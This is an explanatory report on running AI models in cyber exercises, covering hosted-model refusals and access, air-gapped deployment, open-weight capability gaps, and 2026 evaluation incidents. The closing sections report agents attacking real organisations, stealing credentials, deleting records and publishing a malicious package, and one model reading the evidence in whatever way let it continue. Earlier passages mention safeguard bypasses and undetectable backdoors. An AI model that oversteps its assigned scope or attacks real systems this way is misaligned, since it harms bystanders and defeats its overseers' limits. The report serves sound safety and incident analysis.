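Removing the outer filters made almost no difference on these prompts, which suggests that the refusals come mostly from the model's own training. Blue may still be useful for defensive tasks, which the figures don't cover. But organisers who want a model to play the attacker would need Red or something like it.

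Even a model that answers 95% of requests can interrupt an agent by refusing the rest. If each request had an independent 5% chance of refusal, an agent that made 20 requests would finish without a refusal only about 36% of the time. Refusals probably cluster around particular subjects, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

Vetted access solves much of the refusal problem for teams that can get it, but it comes with conditions. Daybreak requires identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes an earlier version of the scheme that covered only approved internal users and workflows and ruled out access for third parties, which would have been awkward for an exercise that invites teams from other organisations. OpenAI has since relaxed that rule for some companies.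 Axios reports that IBM, CrowdStrike and others can now build the models into security products and use them with customers. NATO's Crossed Swords exercise also used Daybreak in 2026, so a large multinational exercise can get access.

A tester who has cyber access can still measure the restricted service by mistake. OpenAI applies the standard safeguards to GPT-6.1 Terra, one of its newer models, if the customer's software leaves out the setting for cyber access.

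A vetted team still sends its most sensitive prompts to the provider, which has agreed to answer them and intends to monitor how the team uses the model.

### Withdrawal and version change

A provider can remove a model for reasons unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version of it, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

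The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious and reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Whoever was right, an organiser whose exercise relied on Fable 5 and began on 13 June would have lost access to the model the evening before.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned the next day after 19 days away. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) confirms the reversal and adds that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Fable 5 has stayed available since then, and in November Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed it as generally available alongside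 two successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

The order was based on nationality, so a similar one could be especially disruptive for multinational exercises such as Defence Cyber Marvel. Vetting did not protect users either, because Mythos 5 was available only to trusted partners and they also lost access. When Anthropic restored access for the US group, it was still working with the government to widen access to its international partners.

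Ordinary retirement is more predictable. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster removal. It may remove preview models with about two weeks' notice. These periods are long enough to plan a single exercise, but too short for a series of annual ones. OpenAI scheduled the August 2025 version of GPT-5 for removal on 11 December 2026. A team that tested it in January 2026 could not run the same test a year later unless OpenAI agreed to provide dedicated capacity after the shutdown, as it sometimes does.

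A model's availability also depends on the product through which a team uses it. On 31 July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 would leave Codex, its coding agent, on 31 August for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account. GPT-5.4 stayed in the API, as did the newer GPT-5.5, and in November OpenAI still listed an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 there. Organisers who want a stable model are therefore better off requesting a dated version through the API than relying on whichever model a chat product currently offers.

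A team that has adapted a hosted model is in a weaker position. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. Existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027, and their adapted models will stop working when OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

### Why a test may not repeat

Naming a dated model version keeps the provider from substituting a newer one, but the hosted service also filters prompts and answers, and it may send some requests to a different model. The provider can change the filters and routing while the model name in the test report stays the same.

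Fable 5, for example, changed while keeping the same name, although Anthropic announced the change. The model returned in July with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the service notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A security test run on 10 June and repeated on 2 July could therefore give different results under the same model name. If the test harness didn't record the notices, the tester would attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

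Anthropic also plans to keep refining its classifiers, so smaller changes are likely. Customers can't inspect the filters and may detect a change only when scores move. Even then, they won't know whether the filters, the model or chance caused the movement. Testers can reduce the uncertainty by repeating a fixed set of tasks at intervals, recording every notice and running competing models on the same day. If they run the weights on their own machines, they can rule out a change by the provider.

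This objection is much weaker in training. A blue team doesn't need its assistant to behave exactly as it did last year, as long as it still gives useful advice.

### Tools on the provider's side

Testers can close the route through a provider's own web search and code execution by leaving these tools off. This removes most of the objection, if the settings work as the tester expects.

Public hosted models may not stay isolated from outside systems during a test. OpenAI's web search has an offline mode that uses only stored copies of pages, but the preview version of the search tool ignores this setting and behaves as if the tester had allowed live access. Even stored copies can spoil an evaluation if they include a published solution to the task. OpenAI's service can also connect to tool servers run by other companies, which apply their own retention rules to the data they receive.

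A newer kind of service runs more of the agent outside the customer's infrastructure. With its Agents API, OpenAI runs the harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the sandbox. The customer can host the sandbox on its own infrastructure or use OpenAI's machines, but OpenAI manages the harness either way. The organisers therefore lose a convenient place to check or block a command before it runs, although they can still add checks at the sandbox. OpenAI also excludes this service from zero retention and keeps its stored data until the customer deletes it.

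### What a special contract can change

Under a zero-retention contract, the usual response to worries about data, the provider does not normally store text after processing it. This removes most of the risk from a later breach of the provider's records and leaves much less for a court to demand. However, the provider still receives every prompt, and its software has to read it. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may store text to comply with the law or combat misuse.

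The provider can narrow the terms later. OpenAI reserves the right to end a customer's zero retention on particular models, after written notice, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. An organisation that runs simulated attacks would want to agree with OpenAI beforehand on how OpenAI will distinguish an exercise from a real attack.

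Anthropic changed its data retention rules for its strongest models twice within three months. When it launched Fable 5, it required 30-day retention even for customers with zero-retention contracts, arguing that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models. In September, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention as a temporary measure. The article's headline overstates this change. In November, 30-day retention was still the default, and the zero-retention option covered only the Fable models and customers' internal business applications, which might not include a multinational exercise.

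The longer-term plan is to let customers hold the monitoring data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores it in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems look for misuse over a rolling period and send warnings to the customer, so Anthropic's staff need not read anything. OpenAI has a similar scheme called Private Safety Processing. Such a system would largely settle the objection to outside reviewers in an exercise, but the text would still leave the exercise twice, once for the model's servers and once for the cloud account.

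Organisers can also reach a model through a private account with a cloud company, as Defence Cyber Marvel did with Amazon. This gives them more control over where the model runs and may mean fewer companies handle the data. Anthropic notes that data it requires customers to retain on Amazon's Bedrock service stays within Amazon's cloud. But Anthropic's rules on retention and filtering for its strongest models apply on every cloud. The June suspension also affected cloud customers, and when Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services, the company said only that Amazon, Google and Microsoft customers would follow as quickly as possible.

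Government cloud regions, which providers set up to meet official security rules, can make it lawful to process data that is barred from public services, but organisers need to check that the model itself runs there. In 2024 Breaking Defense quoted Stephen Wallace, chief technology officer of the US Defense Information Systems Agency, as saying he had often seen products with a front end in a government cloud that sent queries to a commercial model outside it. His agency did not allow this. The remarks are now old, but the check is still worth making because users see the same screen wherever the model runs.

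DeLaCerda points out that a military model approved for sensitive data may still expose one user's prompts to another, which would be a serious problem for prosecutors and defence lawyers who share a system. A red team and a blue team sharing a model during an exercise would have the same problem.

Zero retention, private accounts and government regions deal mainly with data. They don't make a model less likely to refuse attack tasks or guarantee that it will be available next year. A separate agreement for dedicated capacity might help keep the model available, but a government order could still end that access. A team that needs to keep its data in-house, use a model that will carry out attacks and repeat tests exactly has to run the model itself, using either weights it holds or a provider's disconnected version.

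### Where a hosted model is acceptable

A public hosted model is most clearly acceptable for a classroom task with invented data and no tools. Students might paste a made-up server log into a chatbot, ask which entries look suspicious and check the answer against the teacher's. The provider learns nothing of value, and the model cannot run commands. If it refuses or goes offline, the class can use another model. The teacher should still supply the accounts and tell students not to use logs from work.

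A hosted model can also be reasonable in a larger training exercise if the network is fictional and the model only advises. The main remaining risk is that someone gives the model real information, and the people who prepare an exercise may expose more than the people who take part in it. Immersive, for example, gives each lab user a temporary account with no link to their identity and deletes the session's data at the end. But when a customer uploads a document, such as a real security policy, to Immersive's tools for writing new labs and crisis scenarios, the whole file goes to OpenAI in the United States, which stores it for up to 30 days.

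Agents with tools need more care, even on an invented network. The organisers should be confident that the sandbox can't reach anything outside it, that the provider's own tools are off, and that the keys work only from within the exercise. They should also have a second model ready that they have tried on the same tasks.

Testers have to use the live hosted service when they want to measure the service itself. A test of how much help a criminal could get from a public chatbot has to include the chatbot's filters and refusals, so a copy of the model without them would not be a substitute. The same applies to a company checking whether a hosted assistant is safe to give its own analysts. These testers can limit the exposure by writing tasks around invented systems, and they should record the date of each run beside its score.

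## How is a model run without a network connection, and what is lost?

A team can run a model without a network connection by copying the weights and supporting software onto its own machines, then cutting every outside connection. Any team can do this with an open-weight model, and a few governments have had companies install commercial models in a similar way. The work is mostly routine, although software that needs internet access often breaks. The main loss is capability. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by several months on cyber tasks, and an isolated copy falls further behind until someone replaces it.

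### Choosing a model

The licence can rule out a model before anyone downloads it. Forkast (2026) reports that Moonshot AI chose a "Modified-MIT" licence for the weights of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model. The standard MIT licence permits almost any use, so organisers mainly need to read the modifications. For any model, they should check whether they may use it for government work, retrain it, and give copies to teams from other organisations. Some employers also ban software from particular countries. A ban on Chinese models would exclude the strongest open-weight models in the recent cyber tests described below.

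Refusals are a minor problem with these models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a task when AISI tested it, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive tasks set by Irregular, an AI security firm. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their finding is consistent with Irregular's. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, says that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can circumvent its safeguards.

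A model that agrees to attack may still ignore the limits it is given. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory even though Irregular had told it not to. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a comparison of seven models by the security company A Security, which gave each model specific leads to investigate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported findings outside its assigned lead at least 4.5% of the time, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models. In an exercise, a finding outside the lead could be on another team's machine. Organisers should therefore test both how well a model attacks and whether it stays within its instructions.

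### How much memory the model needs

The team's hardware limits which models it can run. The weights have to fit in the memory of the graphics processors, and the sum is simple:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters, the learned numbers in its weights, needs 140 GB at 16 bits each. Many teams compress the weights by storing each number less precisely, and at 4 bits the same model needs 35 GB. Real files are slightly larger because they also store the scaling factors that the compression uses. Compression can make the model less accurate, so a published score for the full model may not apply to the compressed copy.

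The inference server needs further memory for the attention cache. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token so far, each layer of the model computes a "key", which later tokens use to judge how relevant it is, and a "value", which holds the information they take from it. The server stores both so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In the common design, the cache needs:

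bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is for the key and the value. The heads are parallel units within a layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each head stores. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit (2-byte) numbers needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, for each token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 33 GB, nearly as much as the compressed weights.

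Each simultaneous conversation needs its own cache, except for any shared opening text whose cache the server can reuse. The table applies both formulas to the 70-billion-parameter model, assuming no reuse and excluding the server's other working memory.

| Precision of the weights | Weights alone | With one 100,000-token conversation | With four such conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 140 GB | 173 GB | 271 GB |
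| 8 bits | 70 GB | 103 GB | 201 GB |
| 4 bits | 35 GB | 68 GB | 166 GB |

A single processor with 80 GB of memory could barely serve one agent with the 4-bit model, and could not serve four agents with long histories, which grow with every command. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* recommends limiting the length of text if the model's default would cause memory problems. But if the limit is low, the harness has to shorten the history, and if it does this badly, it may drop the instructions on which machines are in scope.

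The largest open-weight models need far more memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast, so its weights would take up 1.4 TB even at 4 bits per parameter. Holding them would require at least 18 processors with 80 GB each, not counting memory for the cache. A team that installs a 70-billion-parameter model instead should expect weaker results than Kimi K3's reported cybersecurity scores.

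### From the connected machine to the isolated one

NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment*, a guide to the company's packaged inference software, divides the installation into two phases. Staff first prepare everything on a machine with internet access, then run the model on an isolated machine that has no outbound access and no keys for online services. A full installation for an exercise might go as follows:

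1. Staff download the weights, the model's configuration files and the inference server, together with every package the server and the harness depend on. They record the exact version of each.
2. They compare each file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the publisher's figure. They also check the publisher's digital signature if there is one.
3. They scan the files for malware and for code that would run when the model loads.
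4. They disconnect the preparation machine and try the whole installation there, including a short task with the agent. A missing file is much easier to fetch at this stage than after the transfer.
5. They copy the bundle to a clean drive, carry it across and calculate the checksums again on the other side.
6. They install from a local package mirror, a server inside the exercise that holds copies of the approved software. The usual installation commands then work without the internet.
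7. They turn off telemetry (automatic reports to the software's makers) and switch each program to its offline mode, if it has one.
8. They start the model with no outside name resolution, the service that turns a name such as a website's into a numerical address. The exercise's own name server should answer only for machines inside, because forwarding a question to an outside server would send data out.

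Step 5 is stricter than NVIDIA's guide, which allows any approved channel, including scp and rsync, two programs that copy files over a network. These may be fine for a firewalled system, but they connect the machines during the copy, so the system is not air-gapped as CNSS defines the term.

The bundle can contain many parts. Cortex, a small open-source project for hosting models, has a tool that lists the software images the team must save before going offline. The list includes a 4.1 GB inference server, two programming environments, two databases and a monitoring program.

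The mirror also affects an evaluation's results. An agent with internet access might download a specialised tool halfway through an attack, while an isolated agent has only what staff put on the mirror. Evaluators should therefore keep the mirror's contents the same for every model they compare and publish a list of them with the scores.

Once the model is running, the team should measure the server's performance with the expected number of agents. *Benchmarking with GuideLLM in air-gapped OpenShift clusters* (Hayes and Bathusha, 2025) describes a workflow for serving a model and measuring its performance on a disconnected cluster.

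### How much the inbound checks can show

Ordinary software can in principle be inspected line by line, but Google (2025) warns that a model is an "uninspectable collection of weights", sometimes with code attached, so an attacker who tampers with it may seriously harm its users. The checks in the installation sequence catch different kinds of tampering.

A checksum shows whether a file has changed since the publisher calculated it. It catches damaged downloads but offers little protection against an attacker who controls the download page and can replace both the file and the checksum. A signature is stronger because the attacker would also need the publisher's signing key or account.

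The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a tool that signs models of any format and size. NVIDIA uses the same signing standard for the models it publishes. A signed manifest lists a hash, a kind of checksum, for every file, so one check covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Checking the configuration matters because changing it can alter the model's behavior even if the weights are intact.

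The person checking a signature has to know whose to expect, because a valid signature from a stranger proves very little. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, shows that the user must name both the claimed signer and the service that confirmed the signer's identity. The tool also accepts ordinary key pairs, which suit an isolated system because staff can carry in the public key beforehand.

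If the team compresses or retrains the model, its hashes change and the publisher's signature no longer matches. The team should therefore check the original before changing it, then sign the new version with its own key. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, wants signatures to cover more of a model's history of changes. Its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents model signing as a step towards tamper-proof records about models.

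The security company HiddenLayer, which worked on the signing project, asks whether a signed model still needs scanning. It does, because a publisher can sign a harmful file by mistake or on purpose. Some older model formats can run code as they load, and a scanner may find that code. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers, which removes this risk from the weights file.

No scanner can reliably detect what a model has learned to do. Someone could have trained it to behave badly when its input contains a certain phrase, and the model file would still look normal. Organisers should therefore treat even a signed and scanned model as untrusted, and rely on the sandbox and the network to limit what it can do.

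### The outside calls that break first

Many programs contact the internet without telling the user. On an isolated machine these calls fail, sometimes with a clear error and sometimes with a long wait or a wrong result. The usual culprits are:

- Package downloads. A harness may install software at the start of each task, and so may the agent itself. Cortex has an offline setting that stops it trying to fetch missing images.
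- Model files. A program may load the weights from disk but look for a smaller file online. In an example from the documentation of h2oGPT, an open-source chat program, the command gives the weights' location on disk but identifies the tokenizer by its name on Hugging Face. The command works offline only if staff have already saved the tokenizer too.
- Hosted graders. Some evaluations send each answer to a second, hosted model for marking. If that call fails, a careless harness may record a wrong answer when nobody marked it.
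- Log services. Teams often send their records to an online dashboard. Without the connection they may finish a run and find that they have no record of it.
- Parts of web pages. The chat page may fetch fonts from Google, and an older h2oGPT guide provides a setting that replaces them with plainer ones.

A local grader can replace the hosted one, but it may mark more leniently or more harshly. Scores from the isolated test are then not directly comparable with published results unless the team uses both graders to mark a sample of answers that it is free to send outside.

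Telemetry is easier to deal with. vLLM, a widely used inference server, reports details such as the type and number of processors, the kind of model and the software version. The published example of a report contains no prompts. Users can turn reporting off with one setting, or read a local copy of the data collected.

Usage reports can't leave a properly isolated network, but turning them off is still worthwhile because failed attempts to contact the software's maker fill the logs and make a suspicious connection harder to notice. Staff should check each setting themselves, because example commands are often written for connected machines. Red Hat's example for its version of vLLM turns usage reports off but leaves the Hugging Face library in online mode and supplies an access token for the site.

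### How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

The best public estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested two leading open-weight models, matched them with closed models that performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates. It put the gap at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

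The narrow one of AISI's two kinds of test had 70 tasks, ranging from work for someone with a little technical knowledge to problems for experts with at least ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

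The other kind used cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. The main range, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack route, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on this range was therefore probably more than seven months, so the headline figure understates it.

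AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. The ranges also had no active defenders. A model that stalled may have lacked either the skill for one step or the ability to sustain a long plan, and the results do not show which. AISI says it did little to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

The comparison also can't show how long open models will take to match the big jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It shows only that a June model had reached the standard of February.

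The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave early results in July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the best US models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The assessment doesn't estimate how many months Kimi K3 is behind the US models.

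Later estimates are similar to AISI's. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and The Straits Times reports that NIST put it about four months behind the leading US systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a higher figure for the same model, using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. In spring 2026, Lyptus Research estimated the gap at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These groups used different tasks and methods, so their rough agreement makes a gap of four to seven months fairly credible.

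Tests that don't measure the gap in months had more mixed results. In A Security's comparison, published in November 2026, the two open-weight models matched or beat all five commercial ones at finding flaws planted in web applications. The company ran every model inside its own attack system, which gave the models leads to follow. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, the testing company Vals found that a DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives in simulated networks, compared with about 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. In the harder scenario, where the model had to break into one company to reach another, the DeepSeek model scored 21 out of 31 and the OpenAI model scored 27.

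The gap seems to widen as attacks get longer. A team may therefore lose little by using an open-weight model to examine one application, but a lot by having it attack a whole network on its own.

### Testing current threats with an older model

A model can fail a security test that a model only a few months newer passes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a well-protected practice network that AISI built without planting a route for the attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a few months older than GPT-6 Astra, failed every time.

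If the network's owner had tested it only with GPT-5.6 Sol, the result would have been falsely reassuring. The range had weaknesses, since nobody was responding to the attacks and a mistake in the router's settings gave the newer models an easier start than AISI intended. These make the result a poor guide to how a real company would fare, but they don't remove the contrast between the models.

A lag of even a few months matters because models are improving quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's estimate that the length of cyber task a leading model can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind, about a third as long. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded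 that trend, so the real difference may be larger.

An isolated model also falls further behind while the team uses it. If it trailed by four to seven months at release, it trails by roughly 10 to 13 six months later. It also lacks information about vulnerabilities that researchers published after its training. Staff can bring in recent security notices with the next transfer, which helps with particular flaws but doesn't make the model better at planning an attack.

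A successful attack by an older model is still good evidence that the tested network is weak, since a newer model could probably do the same, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the network is safe. Organisers can reduce this problem by adding skilled human attackers, or by comparing the local model with a current hosted one on an invented network that they don't mind exposing.

An open-weight model is the right choice for simulating some threats. Criminals can download the same weights without a provider's approval, so a current open-weight model realistically represents what many of them could use. It is a poor stand-in for a government with privileged access to the newest systems.

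### Commercial models in disconnected systems

Some governments can avoid part of this loss by having a company install its model inside a disconnected system. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put GPT-4 into an internet-isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies after 18 months of work. The model could read files that users gave it but did not learn from them.

This early system gave the agencies a model that was already 14 months old, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. That delay was longer than most of the open-weight gaps measured in 2026. Approving and installing software on a classified system takes time, whoever made it.

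Other companies have since offered similar arrangements. In 2025 Google began selling its Gemini models on equipment that customers can run on their own premises with no outside connection. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the US military's classified networks, but kept more control. It said it would deploy them only through the cloud, run its own safety systems and keep cleared staff involved, and that it would not supply models with the safeguards removed.

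OpenAI's conditions would make such a model hard to use as an attacker, because it could refuse the red team's requests as a public service would. A government would need to negotiate access to something like the less restricted models in OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Many foreign participants in an exercise may also lack clearance to use another country's classified system.

A classified network with no internet connection may still link thousands of users and real government systems. An agent that left its sandbox there could reach some of the government's most sensitive machines, so organisers would still need to separate the exercise from the rest of the network.

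### Patching and replacing the model offline

Isolated software still needs security updates, which arrive late because someone has to carry them in. This delay has become more dangerous because AI can use published fixes to build attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM 5.3 security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model worked out the flaws behind the fixes and built a working attack with about $1,000 of computing. It did this for six recent Firefox releases.

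In an isolated exercise, the model may run next to software that is months out of date. It can't look up new fixes online, but staff could bring them in with an update and leave some machines unpatched. The most urgent updates are for the software that confines the agent: the kernel, the hypervisor, the container software and the firewall. Staff should install these on the containment machines before putting the update files anywhere the agent can read.

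A workable update routine starts with the list of versions from the original installation. Someone on the connected side compares it with new security notices, downloads the fixes and puts them through the same checks as the first bundle. Staff try the update on a spare copy of the system before installing it, and keep the old version in case they need to go back. Updating is most convenient between exercises, but a serious flaw in the sandbox is a good reason to stop an exercise that is under way.

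Some problems appear only after weeks or months offline. Security certificates expire, commercial software may need to renew its licence over the internet, and clocks drift apart without a common time source, which makes logs hard to compare. A local time server and a calendar of expiry dates prevent most of these problems.

Replacing the model takes more care than patching, because the new model may behave differently in undocumented ways. The team should run a fixed set of tasks on both models, including some that test whether the agent stays in scope. It should also repeat the memory calculation, since the new model may be much larger or need a bigger cache for each token. Prompts and tools written for the old model may also need changes.

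Evaluators should keep the old weights, the inference server, its settings and the harness even after a better model arrives. They can then run the old and new models on the same tasks and measure how much the threat has grown.

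## What happened when isolation failed in the tests of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations and people during several security tests. In the largest group of cases, the testing company Irregular had connected its practice networks to the internet by mistake. AISI deliberately connected its test to the internet so that agents could download tools, and some agents used the connection to attack strangers. At OpenAI, models broke through a barrier the testers had set up.

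### Networks that Irregular connected by mistake

EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Irregular operated the test environments involved in the incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's disclosure came first, on 30 July, and is by far the most detailed.

Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model broke into an organisation's real systems. Four of these runs were attempts at the same challenge and hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

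All six runs were capture-the-flag challenges. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Neither company knew that the machines were online, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding between the two. Anthropic's reviewers had found all three incidents by 24 July, but the earliest dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

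The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a company for the challenge, and the company's name matched a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and broke in. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had also deleted records. In all four runs, the model's written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real at some point, but it never stopped for that reason.

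Claude Mythos 5 harmed people it was not trying to attack. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting only the fictional company to install it. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026.

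The third model was an internal one that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company found them in August while assembling material for METR, which has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, unnoticed since January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

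Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This result is fairly reassuring, but it depends on the first scan flagging the right transcripts and on a Claude model judging other Claude models correctly.

OpenAI reported a case with Irregular on 4 August. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the instructions again told the model that it had no internet access, the fictional target's name again matched a real domain, and the model exploited the real site. Meta's case involved its Muse Spark model, and Irregular's spokesperson told reporters that the case arose from the same problem as Anthropic's. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real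 people* also names Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI as having disclosed misbehaving agents, but gives no causes.

### Irregular's explanation and its critics

Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents* in August, after its customers had made their disclosures. It concentrates on the challenge in which the target's invented name matched a real domain. Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to anyone, but they missed this little-known domain. The model had to help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company steal data from a production database, and its instructions included the target's name and the internal addresses where it should look. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model attacked the real domain. Irregular says models from several customers did this, so they probably attacked the same organisation.

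It also explains why nobody noticed. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a cyber test are full of attacks by design, so an attack on the wrong machine doesn't stand out. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations. These are convincing reasons for missing the attacks in the logs, but a poor excuse for missing the open connection, which a tester could have found before the first run.

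Irregular's claim that the problem came from a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three July incidents involved a different scenario. The matching name explains the attack by Opus 4.7, but not the package on PyPI or the scan of 9,000 targets. All three did have an open connection. This matters to Irregular's other customers because a fault in how Irregular set up its networks could affect many more of them than a fault in one scenario, which affects only those who used it.

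The account is also unclear about what Irregular intended. CyberScoop reported Irregular's statement that internet access was "unintentionally" available. But in the same post, Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, and promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with the customer. This could mean that Irregular's staff knew some environments could go online and Anthropic's staff did not, but Anthropic says that neither company knew about the misconfiguration.

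Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular stressing that this was not a "sandbox escape". That is true, but it is a weak defense because the models had no barrier to escape from.

SC Media's commentary raises a more practical criticism, which questions whether an evaluator that discovers a wrong setting three months after a test can tell each customer which runs the setting affected. In Anthropic's fourth incident, a complete record of which environments had been online, and when, would have led the reviewers straight to the transcripts they missed in July.

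Irregular says the incident shows nothing notable about any model, because the real site was so badly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. This is a fair point about the models' skill, but Anthropic concluded that the incident does show something notable about their behaviour.

### Did the models believe they were in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The prompt stated that the models were offline, and Anthropic said they had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September the company withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

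Most of the new evidence came from rerunning the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changing what they could see. When Anthropic's researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that the model was interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

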